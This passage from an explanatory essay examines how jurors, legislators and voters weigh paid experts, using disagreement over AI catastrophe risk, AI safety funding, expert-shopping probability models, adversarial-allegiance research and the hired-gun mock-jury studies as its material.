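# How lay decision-makers weigh paid experts on AI risk

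## Paid experts and the people who must judge them

A paid expert is a specialist whose fee, salary, grant or shares come from a party with an interest in what the specialist says. Lay decision-makers, such as jurors, judges, legislators and voters, often have to rely on paid experts because they must decide questions that require knowledge they lack. The philosopher Alvin Goldman recalls in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) that Socrates, in Plato's *Charmides*, wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. Judging experts is harder when two people with good credentials contradict each other, and harder still when someone with a stake in the answer is paying one or both of them.

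The problem is acute for advanced AI. The possible dangers range from cyberattacks and infrastructure failures to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a loss of comparable size and permanence. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 99 percent. Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks it is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Few people know the subject well without earning a living from it, so a lay decision-maker who ignored every paid expert would have almost nobody left to ask.

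### Forms of payment

In a lawsuit, each side may choose an expert witness, called a retained expert, and pay for the witness's time, as the parties did in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. The expert's financial interest can extend well beyond the fee for one case. Goldman points out that a witness whom defence lawyers hire regularly has a reason to give strong testimony, because future work depends on the reputation that testimony earns.

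A salaried expert depends on one employer for years, and an expert who owns shares has personal wealth that depends on the company's prospects. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, examined an article whose seventeen authors wanted AI risks to meet a high standard of evidence before lawmakers adopted far-reaching rules. Five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not disclose, so readers could not take those interests into account. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and others had co-founded firms such as Databricks and Together.ai. The publishers later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the authors or the companies. The undisclosed ties do not settle whether the seventeen were right, and Casper and colleagues were arguing for earlier regulation.

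Nonprofits that study catastrophic risk usually get their income from grants, and by far the largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. By the rough figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), it gave $409 million in 2025, against $60 million from the next largest funder. A single grant can be very large for the group that receives it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient in October 2026 on its *Funders* page.

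Philanthropic and industry money also mix. The research group FAR.AI reported more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its backers included Coefficient and the AI Safety Fund, which gets support from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give about $250 million in 2026. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder runs its work on AI resilience.

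A philanthropic funder usually has no product to protect, but it tends to think the risk is serious enough to spend money on, so a researcher who hopes for another grant has some reason not to find the risk trivial. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that by default it would donate all its equity in the AI companies it invests in to the Against Malaria Foundation. That policy removes one of the funder's financial interests, but grantees still have an interest in the next grant.

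Campaign money differs from all of these because most of it is spent to influence the listener. A super PAC is a committee that may spend without limit on elections if it does not coordinate with the candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers and a handful of executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The donors do not all want the same laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). A legislator who hears expert testimony on AI may therefore be indebted to a witness's employer.

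### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman asks whether a novice, while remaining a novice, can have good reason to believe one expert over a rival. He finds five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of the two (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. His verdict is mixed, "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic about the same list. He thinks people do use these criteria, but that only experts can apply them reliably in a persistent dispute. AI risk is a good test of who is right, since the disagreement has lasted and the claims are mostly forecasts.

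Arguments give novices limited help in judging experts. Goldman calls much of what an expert says esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. He counts it as a sign of superior knowledge when one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, but he warns that coached witnesses can fake this kind of performance. Levy goes further and expects well-prepared debaters to come across better than genuine experts unless the experts are also skilled at debate. Arguments about advanced AI often rest on premises about systems that nobody has built yet, so even specialists cannot check those premises directly.

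Agreement among other experts looks more solid, and Goldman uses some simple probability to show when it is. Take a claim H and two experts, X and Y, who both believe it. The weight of their joint belief is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. It breaks into two factors:

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

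multiplied by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

Suppose two experts, X and Y, are each three times as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. If they reach their views independently, their shared belief in the claim multiplies its odds by nine. If Y always repeats X's view, Y's agreement adds nothing, and the odds are multiplied only by three. The same holds if Y follows X 80 percent of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement adds weight only if it is more likely when X is right than when X is wrong. The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes the general principle that Goldman draws from this and argues that the proof relies on an illegitimate assumption.

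Experts disagree too much about AI risk for a head count to settle it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats figures from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI. The median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent in the worried group and 0.12 percent among the sceptics. A novice also doesn't know how independent the members of either group are. Safety researchers may share a funder and company scientists may share an employer, and Levy argues that judging how much dependence is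 too much takes detailed knowledge of the field.

Credentials present a similar problem. Goldman treats a degree or a professorship as a kind of agreement, since the people who award it are certifying that the holder has mastered what they accept. Levy observes that long disputes tend to have experts with excellent credentials on both sides, as this one does. It is also unclear which credentials should count. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts least familiar with the basic concepts of AI safety were also the least worried. Worried specialists will attribute this to ignorance among the sceptics, but sceptics can answer that the people who take up the subject were already worried.

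Goldman's rule about interests is common sense. If one expert has a clear bias, the other has none, and the novice has nothing else to go on, the novice should trust the unbiased one. He cites a study of published analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. The rule helps less when both sides have something at stake. Levy notes that scientists live on grants and compete for prestige, and that a novice may be unable to judge whose incentives distort more. Goldman also worries that the members of a field may all overstate their findings to attract money, in which case their agreement hides the bias. Even so, who pays an expert is among the easiest facts for a lay person to find out, and doing so usually takes no technical knowledge.

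Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Ordinary people can't now judge a prediction that a solar eclipse will occur in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether it was right, and an astronomer who keeps being right has earned belief. A forecast of existential catastrophe can't be checked this way, because nobody would be left to score it if it came true. Accuracy on nearer predictions might serve as a substitute, and the Forecasting Research Institute has tested this idea. In 2022 it collected forecasts from 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction), and by September 2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known. AI progress had surprised the specialists less than the superforecasters. For example, specialists had given an 8.6 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the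 International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while superforecasters had given 2.3 percent. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so a good short-run record does not yet show whom to believe about extinction.

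Less extreme claims will be easier to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, in a survey from May and June 2026, the median AI expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. That forecast can eventually be checked, but a legislator who has to vote this year cannot wait for the result. Goldman notes that jurors cannot go out and look up witnesses' records during a trial.

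### Two routes to belief

Goldman asks what a novice would be justified in believing, while psychologists ask how people actually come to believe a speaker. Psychologists' answers still draw on two models from the early 1980s. Valez, Neal and Kovera (2016) explain in *Juries, Witnesses, and Persuasion* that listeners who are able and motivated to follow the content judge a message by its arguments (central processing), while those who lack the ability or motivation rely on cues such as the speaker's status or likability, or the number of points made (peripheral processing). Complicated testimony makes people more likely to rely on these cues.

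Much of what the cues convey is the speaker's credibility, which has two main parts. Expertise is the listener's impression that the speaker knows the answer, and trustworthiness is the impression that the speaker will report it honestly. Some psychologists who study witnesses add likability and confidence. A driver whose mechanic says the brake pads need replacing may have full confidence in the mechanic's expertise but much less in the mechanic's honesty, because the mechanic earns money from the job. Measuring the worn pad would be central processing, while relying on the certificate on the wall or the size of the bill would be peripheral. Levy also uses brake pads to point out that if the new ones work well, the driver learns that the mechanic can fit them but almost nothing about whether the old ones needed replacing.

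An expert's pay bears mainly on their trustworthiness. Valez and colleagues class it as a peripheral cue. That label can make attention to pay sound lazy, but on Goldman's account pay is often reasonable evidence, and may be some of the best available to a listener who cannot follow the argument. The problem is that people may give it far too much or too little weight.

### What a mock jury can measure

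Most of the experimental evidence on that point comes from mock juries, in which participants read or watch a staged trial and give a verdict. The other methods have serious defects. Researchers cannot tell from court records whether the expert or something else in the case moved the jury. Real jurors can say in interviews what they think swayed them, but people are poor judges of that. In a mock-jury experiment, the researcher changes only one feature of the case and assigns participants at random to the different versions, so any systematic difference in their verdicts must come from that change. Valez and colleagues describe one such study, in which every participant received the same expert testimony and only the witness's apparent confidence varied. The moderately confident witness was the most persuasive and the unconfident one the least. The hired-gun experiments vary the witness's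 fee in the same way.

This control makes the experiments less realistic. The case is simulated, sometimes only in a written summary, and a fee that fills one line of a short summary may stand out more than it would in a three-week trial. Many studies use students, and many collect individual verdicts without deliberation, so they miss whatever a real jury's discussion would correct or amplify. The verdicts also have no real consequences. Edith Greene, in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials*, weighs this limitation against the inability of archival studies to establish causes, and places more confidence in replicated findings.

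Small samples are a further weakness. With 50 participants in each of two groups, and opinion evenly divided, chance will produce a gap of ten percentage points or more between the groups about one time in three. An experiment of that size can detect a large effect of payment but will often miss a modest one.

Mock juries can therefore help with only part of the problem, which comes down to three questions: how a fee should affect belief in an expert if the listener reasons well, how it affects the belief of actual listeners, and how the setting changes the answer. A juror hears sworn witnesses under cross-examination, a legislator hears invited witnesses for a few minutes each, and a voter may see only a quotation in the news.

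## What a paid opinion is worth as evidence

As in Goldman's example of two experts who agree, a listener who reasons well multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. In *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence* (1999), Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, gives the example of a juror who thinks the odds are 1 to 2 that X shot Y before a bystander testifies to having seen it happen. If the probability of that testimony is 0.8 when X did it and 0.1 when X did not, the likelihood ratio is 8 and the new odds are 4 to 1. If the juror had started at odds of 1 to 10, the same testimony would raise them only to 1 to 1.25, which falls short of the "more likely than not" standard in a civil case.

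Suppose a lawsuit turns on whether an AI company released a model with safeguards that users could easily bypass. An expert who examines the model will support that claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.3, or 2.67, so a juror who starts at 50 percent and hears a randomly chosen expert support the claim should move to 73 percent. These probabilities are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, but they are enough to show how money affects the ratio.

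Payment matters only if it changes one of those two probabilities, which it can do by affecting which expert the juror hears or what that expert says. *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, lists three kinds of biased witness: the "hired gun", the expert who unconsciously tries to be a good member of the team, and the outlier whose fringe views happen to suit one side. The first two have let the job influence their testimony, but the outlier may be sincere and may have held the same view for years before a lawyer chose them for it.

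### Expert shopping

Expert shopping means consulting several experts and presenting only one who agrees. Suppose each expert has an 80 percent chance of supporting a true claim and a 30 percent chance of supporting a false one, and the plaintiff may consult five experts whose errors are independent of one another. The chance that at least one supports the claim is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 0.9997, if the claim is true, and 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.832, if it is false. The ratio of these chances is 1.20, down from 2.67 for one randomly chosen expert, so a juror who starts at 50 percent should reach only 55 percent. The expert who testifies may be honest and competent, and may say exactly what a randomly chosen expert would have said. The testimony is still weaker evidence, because the plaintiff would probably have found someone to give it even if the claim were false.

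The defence can search as well. If it consults five experts and none will deny the claim, all five must have supported it. The probability of this is 0.8⁵ (0.328) if the claim is true and 0.3⁵ (0.0024) if it is false. The defence's silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 135, which raises the juror's probability that the claim is true from 50 percent to above 99 percent. The table gives both ratios for searches of different sizes.

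| Experts a side may consult | Ratio if the plaintiff presents a supporter | Belief, starting from 50% | Ratio if the defence finds no dissenter | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 73% | 2.67 | 73% |
| 2 | 1.88 | 65% | 7.11 | 88% |
| 3 | 1.51 | 60% | 19 | 95% |
| 5 | 1.20 | 55% | 135 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 1.03 | 51% | about 18,000 | over 99.9% |

Usually both sides find an expert who supports them. If each side has searched among five experts, the combined likelihood ratio for that outcome is 0.81, which should move a juror from 50 percent to 45 percent. The jury therefore learns very little from the conflicting testimony of two qualified experts, despite its considerable expense.

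The law professor Jonah Gelbach calls hiring experts until one gives a helpful result "expert mining", because it resembles repeating a statistical test until it gives the desired answer. His example in *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure* (2014) is a soil test that wrongly reports contamination 5 percent of the time. A plaintiff who repeats it 15 times on clean soil has a 54 percent chance of at least one false alarm, and after 100 repetitions a false alarm is almost certain. If the test detects real contamination 75 percent of the time, a defendant with contaminated soil has a 25 percent chance of a clean result on the first attempt and a 94 percent chance within ten. Expert mining therefore tends to be cheaper for the side that does not carry the burden of proof, which is often the defendant. In Gelbach's model, once the stakes are high enough, each side does best to keep hiring until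 it gets a helpful result, whatever the other side does. Both sides always succeed, so their experts' testimony carries no information.

Jurors rarely learn about a party's search for an expert. In US federal civil cases, an expert who will testify must generally write a report, and the other side may question the expert before trial. Rule 26(b)(4)(D) ordinarily bars the other side from questioning experts whom a party consulted but will not call. When Gelbach wrote, the courts had not settled whether the other side could even learn those experts' names.

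Posner suggested requiring lawyers to name every expert they had approached. If the plaintiff hired the first expert interviewed and the defendant the twentieth, the jury could reasonably infer that the defendant's case was weaker. Suppose each expert has an 80 percent chance of supporting a true claim and a 30 percent chance of supporting a false one, and jurors learn that the plaintiff's first four experts rejected the claim and the fifth supported it. The likelihood ratio is then (0.2⁴ × 0.8)/(0.7⁴ × 0.3), or 0.018, and jurors' belief in the claim drops from 50 percent to below 2 percent. With the search hidden, the same witness raised it to 55 percent. Gelbach thinks compulsory disclosure would make shopping for experts less attractive but would not generally end it.

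Christopher Robertson, another law professor, doubts that counting consultations addresses the main problem. *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* (2014) argues that competent lawyers seldom draw experts at random, since each new one takes many hours of expensive time. Lawyers can usually predict an opinion from the expert's publications, past cases and reputation, so they pick a favourable expert at the first attempt. Robertson cites a study which found that only 21 percent of doctors who often testified about neurological injuries at birth split their testimony almost evenly between plaintiffs and defendants. If a lawyer can always find a supporter this way, whether or not the claim is true, the ratio is exactly 1, yet the lawyer has only one consultation to disclose. Robertson proposes that an intermediary choose a blinded expert, who does not know which side is asking.

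This kind of selection doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Posner gives the example of antitrust economics, where one respectable economist might be a "hawk" and another a "dove", each with a long publication record consistent with their testimony. He admits he has no solution, because a neutral expert may not exist. A party that wanted a witness on AI catastrophe could likewise call LeCun or Yampolskiy, depending on its side, and neither would have to change his view.

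### When experts are not independent

Even independent opinions predict one another to some extent, because each depends partly on what is true. Robertson notes that a party whose first blinded expert is unfavourable will probably find the second unfavourable too. In the safeguards example, a plaintiff who thinks the claim is 50 percent likely to be right should lower that estimate to 22 percent after one expert rejects it. The chance that the next expert will support the claim then drops from 55 percent to 41 percent.

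Real experts are usually less independent than that. They read the same papers, trained in the same departments and may rely on the same test of the model, so they can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose there is an even chance that some shared source leads all five experts to the same opinion, and that otherwise they judge independently. The ratio for a plaintiff who finds a supporter rises from 1.20 to 1.59, because the plaintiff gains less from searching when the experts tend to agree. The ratio for a defence that finds nobody falls from 135 to 3.7. If the five always agree, both ratios return to 2.67.

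The defence's silence also means little if the defence never looked for favourable evidence. Even a 10 percent chance that it didn't look reduces the ratio from 135 to 3.9. Posner lets the jury hold missing evidence against a party only if that party should have been able to get favourable evidence cheaply. A company with billions of dollars at stake nearly always could, but a family suing it, or a small campaign group at a hearing, may have been unable to afford even one expert.

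### Influence and the size of the fee

Influence, unlike selection, changes the expert's opinion. Suppose 30 percent of experts say whatever the payer wants and the rest judge as before. A randomly chosen expert whom the plaintiff pays will now support the claim with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.86, if it is true, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.51, if it is false. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.69, down from 2.67 without influence, so an initial belief of 50 percent rises to 63 percent instead of 73 percent. If the plaintiff can consult five such experts and present one who supports the claim, the ratio falls to 1.03.

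None of these calculations includes the size of the fee. An expert who was chosen at random and would have given the same opinion for free has a ratio of 2.67, whether paid $1,000 an hour or nothing. A larger fee lowers the ratio if it makes more experts compliant. If the compliant share rises from 30 to 50 percent, for example, the ratio drops to 1.38. A larger fee can also raise the ratio by attracting a better expert. One who would support the claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false has a ratio of 4.5. High rates may also discourage shopping, since each extra consultation costs more.

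A juror may therefore learn more from an expert's prospect of further work than from the hourly rate. American law forbids paying an expert witness according to the result, so Posner reasons that someone who testifies once has nothing to gain from slanting the evidence. A regular witness has an incentive to win more work, as Goldman described, but also a reputation that a judge's public criticism can damage. A juror who learns that an expert has worked for the same side forty times learns much more about selection and influence than the rate alone would show, however jurors interpret the rate in practice.

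### An experiment on influence

The 30 percent was an assumption, but there is good evidence that being hired shifts experts' opinions towards the side that hired them, an effect psychologists call adversarial allegiance. Researchers had already found that scores in real Texas cases tended to favour the hiring side, but lawyers might simply have picked experts who already tended to score high or low. According to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training*, Daniel Murrie and his colleagues ran a controlled experiment to rule that out. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) reports that they paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offender files, deceiving some into believing they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence.

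Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how researchers offered free training to professionals who agreed to come back and score files, at $100 each, for what they were told was an out-of-state justice system. The training covered two common tools: the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which rates psychopathic traits, and the Static-99, which estimates the risk that a sex offender will reoffend. Of the 118 people who signed up, 108 returned three weeks later. A retired lawyer told half of them that he represented the prosecution and the other half that he represented the defence, and gave each group a 15-minute talk suited to that side. The files came from real past cases, with the identifying details removed. Only four participants guessed that the job was fake.

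On the three main files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored offenders about three points higher on the PCL-R, on average, than those who thought they were working for the defence. The researchers then paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. The prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29 percent of the pairs, while normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3 percent. Six points can matter a great deal because 30 is the usual threshold for concern. In research settings, two people scoring the same offender come within two points of each other 92 percent of the time.

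Murrie and colleagues found effects of up to d = 0.85, where d is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.85 means that about 80 percent of the defence experts scored the offender below the prosecution experts' average. In a random pairing of one expert from each group, the prosecution's expert would give the higher score about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if allegiance had no effect.

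Experts on both sides earned the same money for the same work, so the size of the fee cannot explain the gap. Believing they were on one side, after a short talk with its lawyer, was enough to produce the gap. UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom* adds that not every expert showed the bias. The study had no neutral group, so the researchers could not tell whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. The experts might have been more careful if they had expected to defend their scores in court. But a real case can also involve months of work with the lawyers and the hope of being hired again, which could make the effect larger.

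The participants did not recognise the bias in themselves. When the researchers sent them the scores, people in the public sector thought private practitioners would be vulnerable to it, and experienced and inexperienced evaluators suspected each other. A juror therefore has little reason to give an opinion more weight because the expert sincerely promises to be impartial.

The effect was weaker on the Static-99, which leaves less to the evaluator's judgement than the PCL-R, a psychopathy test. A forecast of catastrophe from AI systems that do not yet exist leaves more to judgement than either. Murrie and colleagues did not test AI experts, so applying the finding to them is an inference, but there is no obvious reason computer scientists would be immune.

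Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a later survey, in which Caroline Chevalier and colleagues asked 109 evaluators how they report Static-99R scores. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour reporting practices that conveyed the lowest possible risk. The experiment was necessary because the survey alone cannot show whether evaluators adapted to their clients or clients chose evaluators who already reported scores that way.

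### When competition brings out the truth

Lawyers often answer worries about paid experts by pointing out that the other side has a strong incentive to expose a bad one. Economists have worked out when that answer holds. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985), the classic analysis, assumes that the parties supply verifiable information, so they can hide facts but cannot invent them.

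Competition is sometimes unnecessary under that assumption. Suppose an AI company has run ten safety tests on a model and tells a legislator about only seven, all with good results. A legislator who knows that there were ten tests and that the company wants approval should assume that the other three went badly. The company then gains by revealing any result that is better than the legislator would assume, so it ends up revealing all of them. This works only if the legislator knows what information ought to exist and what the company wants. A legislator who has never heard of the other three tests will judge the model by the seven good results alone.

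Milgrom and Roberts find that adding a rival is not generally enough to help an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, such as the ignorant legislator. But the decision-maker needs much less knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because any fact that hurts one party helps another, which will reveal it. This works only if the rival has the fact. A plaintiff who has obtained the company's test records through the court can produce the three bad results, but an outside critic at a hearing may not know that they exist. Two AI companies that compete fiercely for customers may also both prefer that nobody discuss a weakness their models share.

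Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, model jurors who start out biased and treat the evidence as a random sample, although each side has picked what to show. In the model, these jurors still reach the decision that full information would support, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence. Posner's explanation is that the side with the stronger case can find favourable evidence more cheaply.

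Suppose, as a simplified case, that 70 percent of honest test results would favour the plaintiff. Each side pays the same for a test, reports only the results that help it, and wins with a probability equal to its share of the reported results. The plaintiff needs about 1.4 tests on average for each useful result, and the defendant about 3.3. If both have the same amount at stake and follow their best strategies, the plaintiff reports seven results for every three the defendant reports. Jurors who simply count the reported results will correctly conclude that 70 percent of the evidence favours the plaintiff.

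The conclusion depends heavily on the balance between the parties' stakes. If the defendant has three times as much at stake as the plaintiff, the jurors in this simplified version see 7 results for the plaintiff to every 9 for the defendant, and the side with the weaker case comes out ahead. Farmer and Pecorino (2000), in *Does jury bias matter?*, object to the original model on another ground. They find that when the parties can choose whether to litigate, strong prior beliefs among jurors tend to worsen the quality of the cases filed, so jury bias does matter.

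Naive counting also fails when each side presents a single expert, because the jury sees one against one instead of 7 to 3. Robertson makes the same complaint about trials in general, since two opposing experts always over-represent whichever view is rarer in the field, so that a specialism that divides 95 to 5 looks evenly split to the jury.

Sometimes both sides have the same facts and disagree only about what they mean. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, model a trial in which each side offers the court an interpretation of shared evidence. Let L_P and L_D be the likelihoods of the plaintiff's and defendant's interpretations, meaning how probable the evidence would be if each were correct. The plaintiff wins with probability

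L_P^λ / (L_P^λ + L_D^λ),

where λ measures how well the court can tell the two likelihoods apart. If the plaintiff's interpretation is twice as likely as the defendant's, the plaintiff wins 50 percent of the time when λ is 0, 67 percent when it is 1 and 89 percent when it is 3. A court with perfect discernment forces both sides to offer the best interpretation, because the opponent could beat anything less likely. A court that makes mistakes gives each side a reason to exaggerate, since an extreme claim pays more if it wins and now has some chance of winning. When the evidence makes exaggeration cheaper in one direction than the other, the court's decisions lean towards the side with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. The bias shrinks as the court's judgement improves or the evidence grows.

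Disputes about the long-term dangers of AI often take this form. Lay decision-makers are poor at ranking the rival interpretations, and decisive evidence may be years away, so under the model paid advocates on both sides have strong reason to overstate their case.

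## How payment changes belief in an expert

A juror who reasoned purely from likelihood ratios would give little weight to an expert's hourly rate and much more to how often the expert had worked for the same side. Psychologists have tested how people actually use such facts, and their best-known finding is the hired-gun effect, in which people lose belief in an expert who seems to testify for money. The experiments don't show that jurors distrust expensive witnesses in general, and some later studies found no direct effect of payment at all.

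### The hired-gun experiments

The standard evidence is *Hired Gun Effect* (Cooper and Neuhaus, 2000), which describes three mock-jury experiments. In the first, participants heard complex scientific testimony in a civil case, and the researchers varied the expert's fee and credentials independently. *Enhancing Credibility in the Courtroom*, Vierling's 2003 article for expert witnesses, reports that the mock jurors believed the plaintiff's case in every version except the one in which a highly credentialed expert received a very large fee. They disliked that expert, whom they found annoying and unconvincing.

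Neither strong credentials nor a large fee made the expert less believable alone, but the two together did. Credentials usually help an expert whose testimony is hard to follow, as *Complex scientific testimony* had shown in 1996, so this result is odd. Cooper and Neuhaus concluded that the combination made the expert look like a hired gun. Perhaps the jurors didn't know whether the expert made a living from testifying, and guessed from the credentials and the fee. They may have assumed that an eminent scientist on a huge fee did, while a less distinguished one on the same fee was just lucky to get it.

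In the next experiment, every expert had high credentials, and the researchers varied the fee and how often the expert had testified before, which the first experiment had left out. The plaintiff's expert failed to persuade jurors when he was highly paid and testified often, just as the eminent, expensive expert had failed in the first experiment. Vierling attributes this failure to the combination of high pay and frequent testimony. If that is right, jurors did not penalize an eminent, highly paid expert who rarely testified, which fits the idea that participants in the first experiment had assumed their expert testified often.

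The last experiment tested whether these cues matter only when jurors cannot follow the argument. The plaintiff in this case blamed his cancer on PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals. Valez and colleagues, in the magazine The Jury Expert, quote an easy and a hard version of one of the expert's answers. In the easy version, the expert describes "several different forms of liver disease" in rodents, monkeys and people. In the hard version, the expert reports "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis, and lymphoid atrophy in both spleen and thymus", which means an enlarged liver, enlarged liver cells and shrunken immune tissue.

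Participants who heard the hard version held high pay and frequent court appearances against the expert and decided "not to believe the expert's testimony", a phrase Vierling quotes from the paper. Those who heard the easy version did not care about either fact. Cooper and Neuhaus explain this as a switch from central to peripheral processing once the testimony became too hard to follow.

The easy and hard answers differ in evidence as well as vocabulary, though. The easy one mentions disease in humans, while the hard one mentions it only in monkeys, which is weaker evidence about a human plaintiff. People who heard the easy answer may therefore have been indifferent to the expert's pay partly because the testimony was stronger. The result is also for high pay combined with frequent testimony, so it doesn't show what a large fee would have done alone.

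Ignoring the fee is not obviously better reasoning, either. A juror who understands an expert's plain account of a study of rats still can't check whether the expert left out other studies, or how many experts the plaintiff's lawyers tried first. Expert shopping lowers the value of clear testimony as much as that of obscure testimony. The jurors who heard the easy version may have felt able to judge the evidence when they could judge only part of it. The same could easily happen with a fluent witness on the dangers of AI, because a listener can follow a simple account of how a system might escape human control without being able to tell how likely that is.

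### Studies that find little effect of pay

Advice to trial lawyers about expert witnesses' fees has become less cautious. A post on the legal site JD Supra cites Cunius's *The Hired Gun* (2021) as showing no direct correlation between compensation and credibility. The study, from California State University, Los Angeles, examined how an expert's gender, pay and other characteristics affect jurors. The post also observes that jurors follow the opinions of paid experts every day.

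This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the hired-gun experiments did not find a simple effect of pay either. They found that a large fee reduces belief in an expert when it is combined with certain other factors. Suppose an experiment varies the fee and the expert's credentials across four groups of 50. In three groups, 60 percent believe the expert, but in the group that hears about an eminent expert on a large fee, only 40 percent do. Averaged over both levels of credentials, the large fee lowers belief by ten percentage points. An experiment of that size would find a ten-point difference statistically significant only about 30 percent of the time, so a researcher who looked only for a direct link between pay and belief would usually miss the effect.

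Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, tested the effect of an expert being hired. In their first study, 464 American adults read about a trial, based on a real case, of a highway patrol officer charged with murdering a student. A DNA expert testified that traces on the victim's car door handle came from the defendant. Some participants read that the expert was the technician who had processed the sample, some that he supervised the laboratory, and some that he was an outside researcher who had only reviewed its report. The researchers used the outside researcher to represent a hired expert. He had a PhD and did no worse than the laboratory's own experts with PhDs, so they dropped him from their later studies.

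This was a weak test of the hired-gun effect, because the description of the outsider did not mention a fee and participants were not told which side had hired him. With about a hundred people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 20 percentage points in guilty verdicts between any two groups, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller, so it could have missed a modest penalty. One analysis in *The Message or the Messenger* hints at such a penalty. It ranked the three roles by closeness to the evidence, with the hired expert furthest away, and each step closer multiplied the odds of a guilty verdict by 1.34. But the hired expert also had the least to do with the laboratory's work, so the ranking can't separate distrust of a hired witness from a preference for someone who handled the sample.

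Participants' satisfaction with the explanation was a much stronger predictor. Each extra point on a seven-point scale was associated with 1.88 times the odds of a guilty verdict. Across three studies with 1,853 participants, satisfaction was the only factor that consistently predicted how much expertise people saw in the witness and, through that, their verdicts. In the first study this is only a correlation, and people who already thought the officer guilty may have been easier to satisfy.

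Another recent result is weak evidence for the hired-gun effect. In *The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility* (2025), mock jurors accepted an insanity defence more often after reading testimony from an expert with a master's degree than from one with a PhD and years of experience. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they suggested that the better-qualified witness may have looked like a hired gun. That would fit the experiment in which eminence and a large fee together badly damaged a witness's credibility. But they proposed this explanation only after seeing the result, so it still needs to be tested.

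### Fee size, contrast and clarity

Three differences between the studies could account for the mixed findings. One is the size of the fee. Vierling describes the damaging fee in the first hired-gun experiment as very large, and Valez and colleagues call the fees in the PCB case extremely high or low. Jurors presumably expect a doctor or scientist to charge for a day's work, so they learn nothing new from an ordinary professional rate. Barnett (2021), a lawyer writing for other plaintiffs' attorneys, warns that jurors who learn about an expert's income may not care. He recommends ordering the questions so that jurors conclude the expert is slanting the testimony for money, because the income alone does not prove it.

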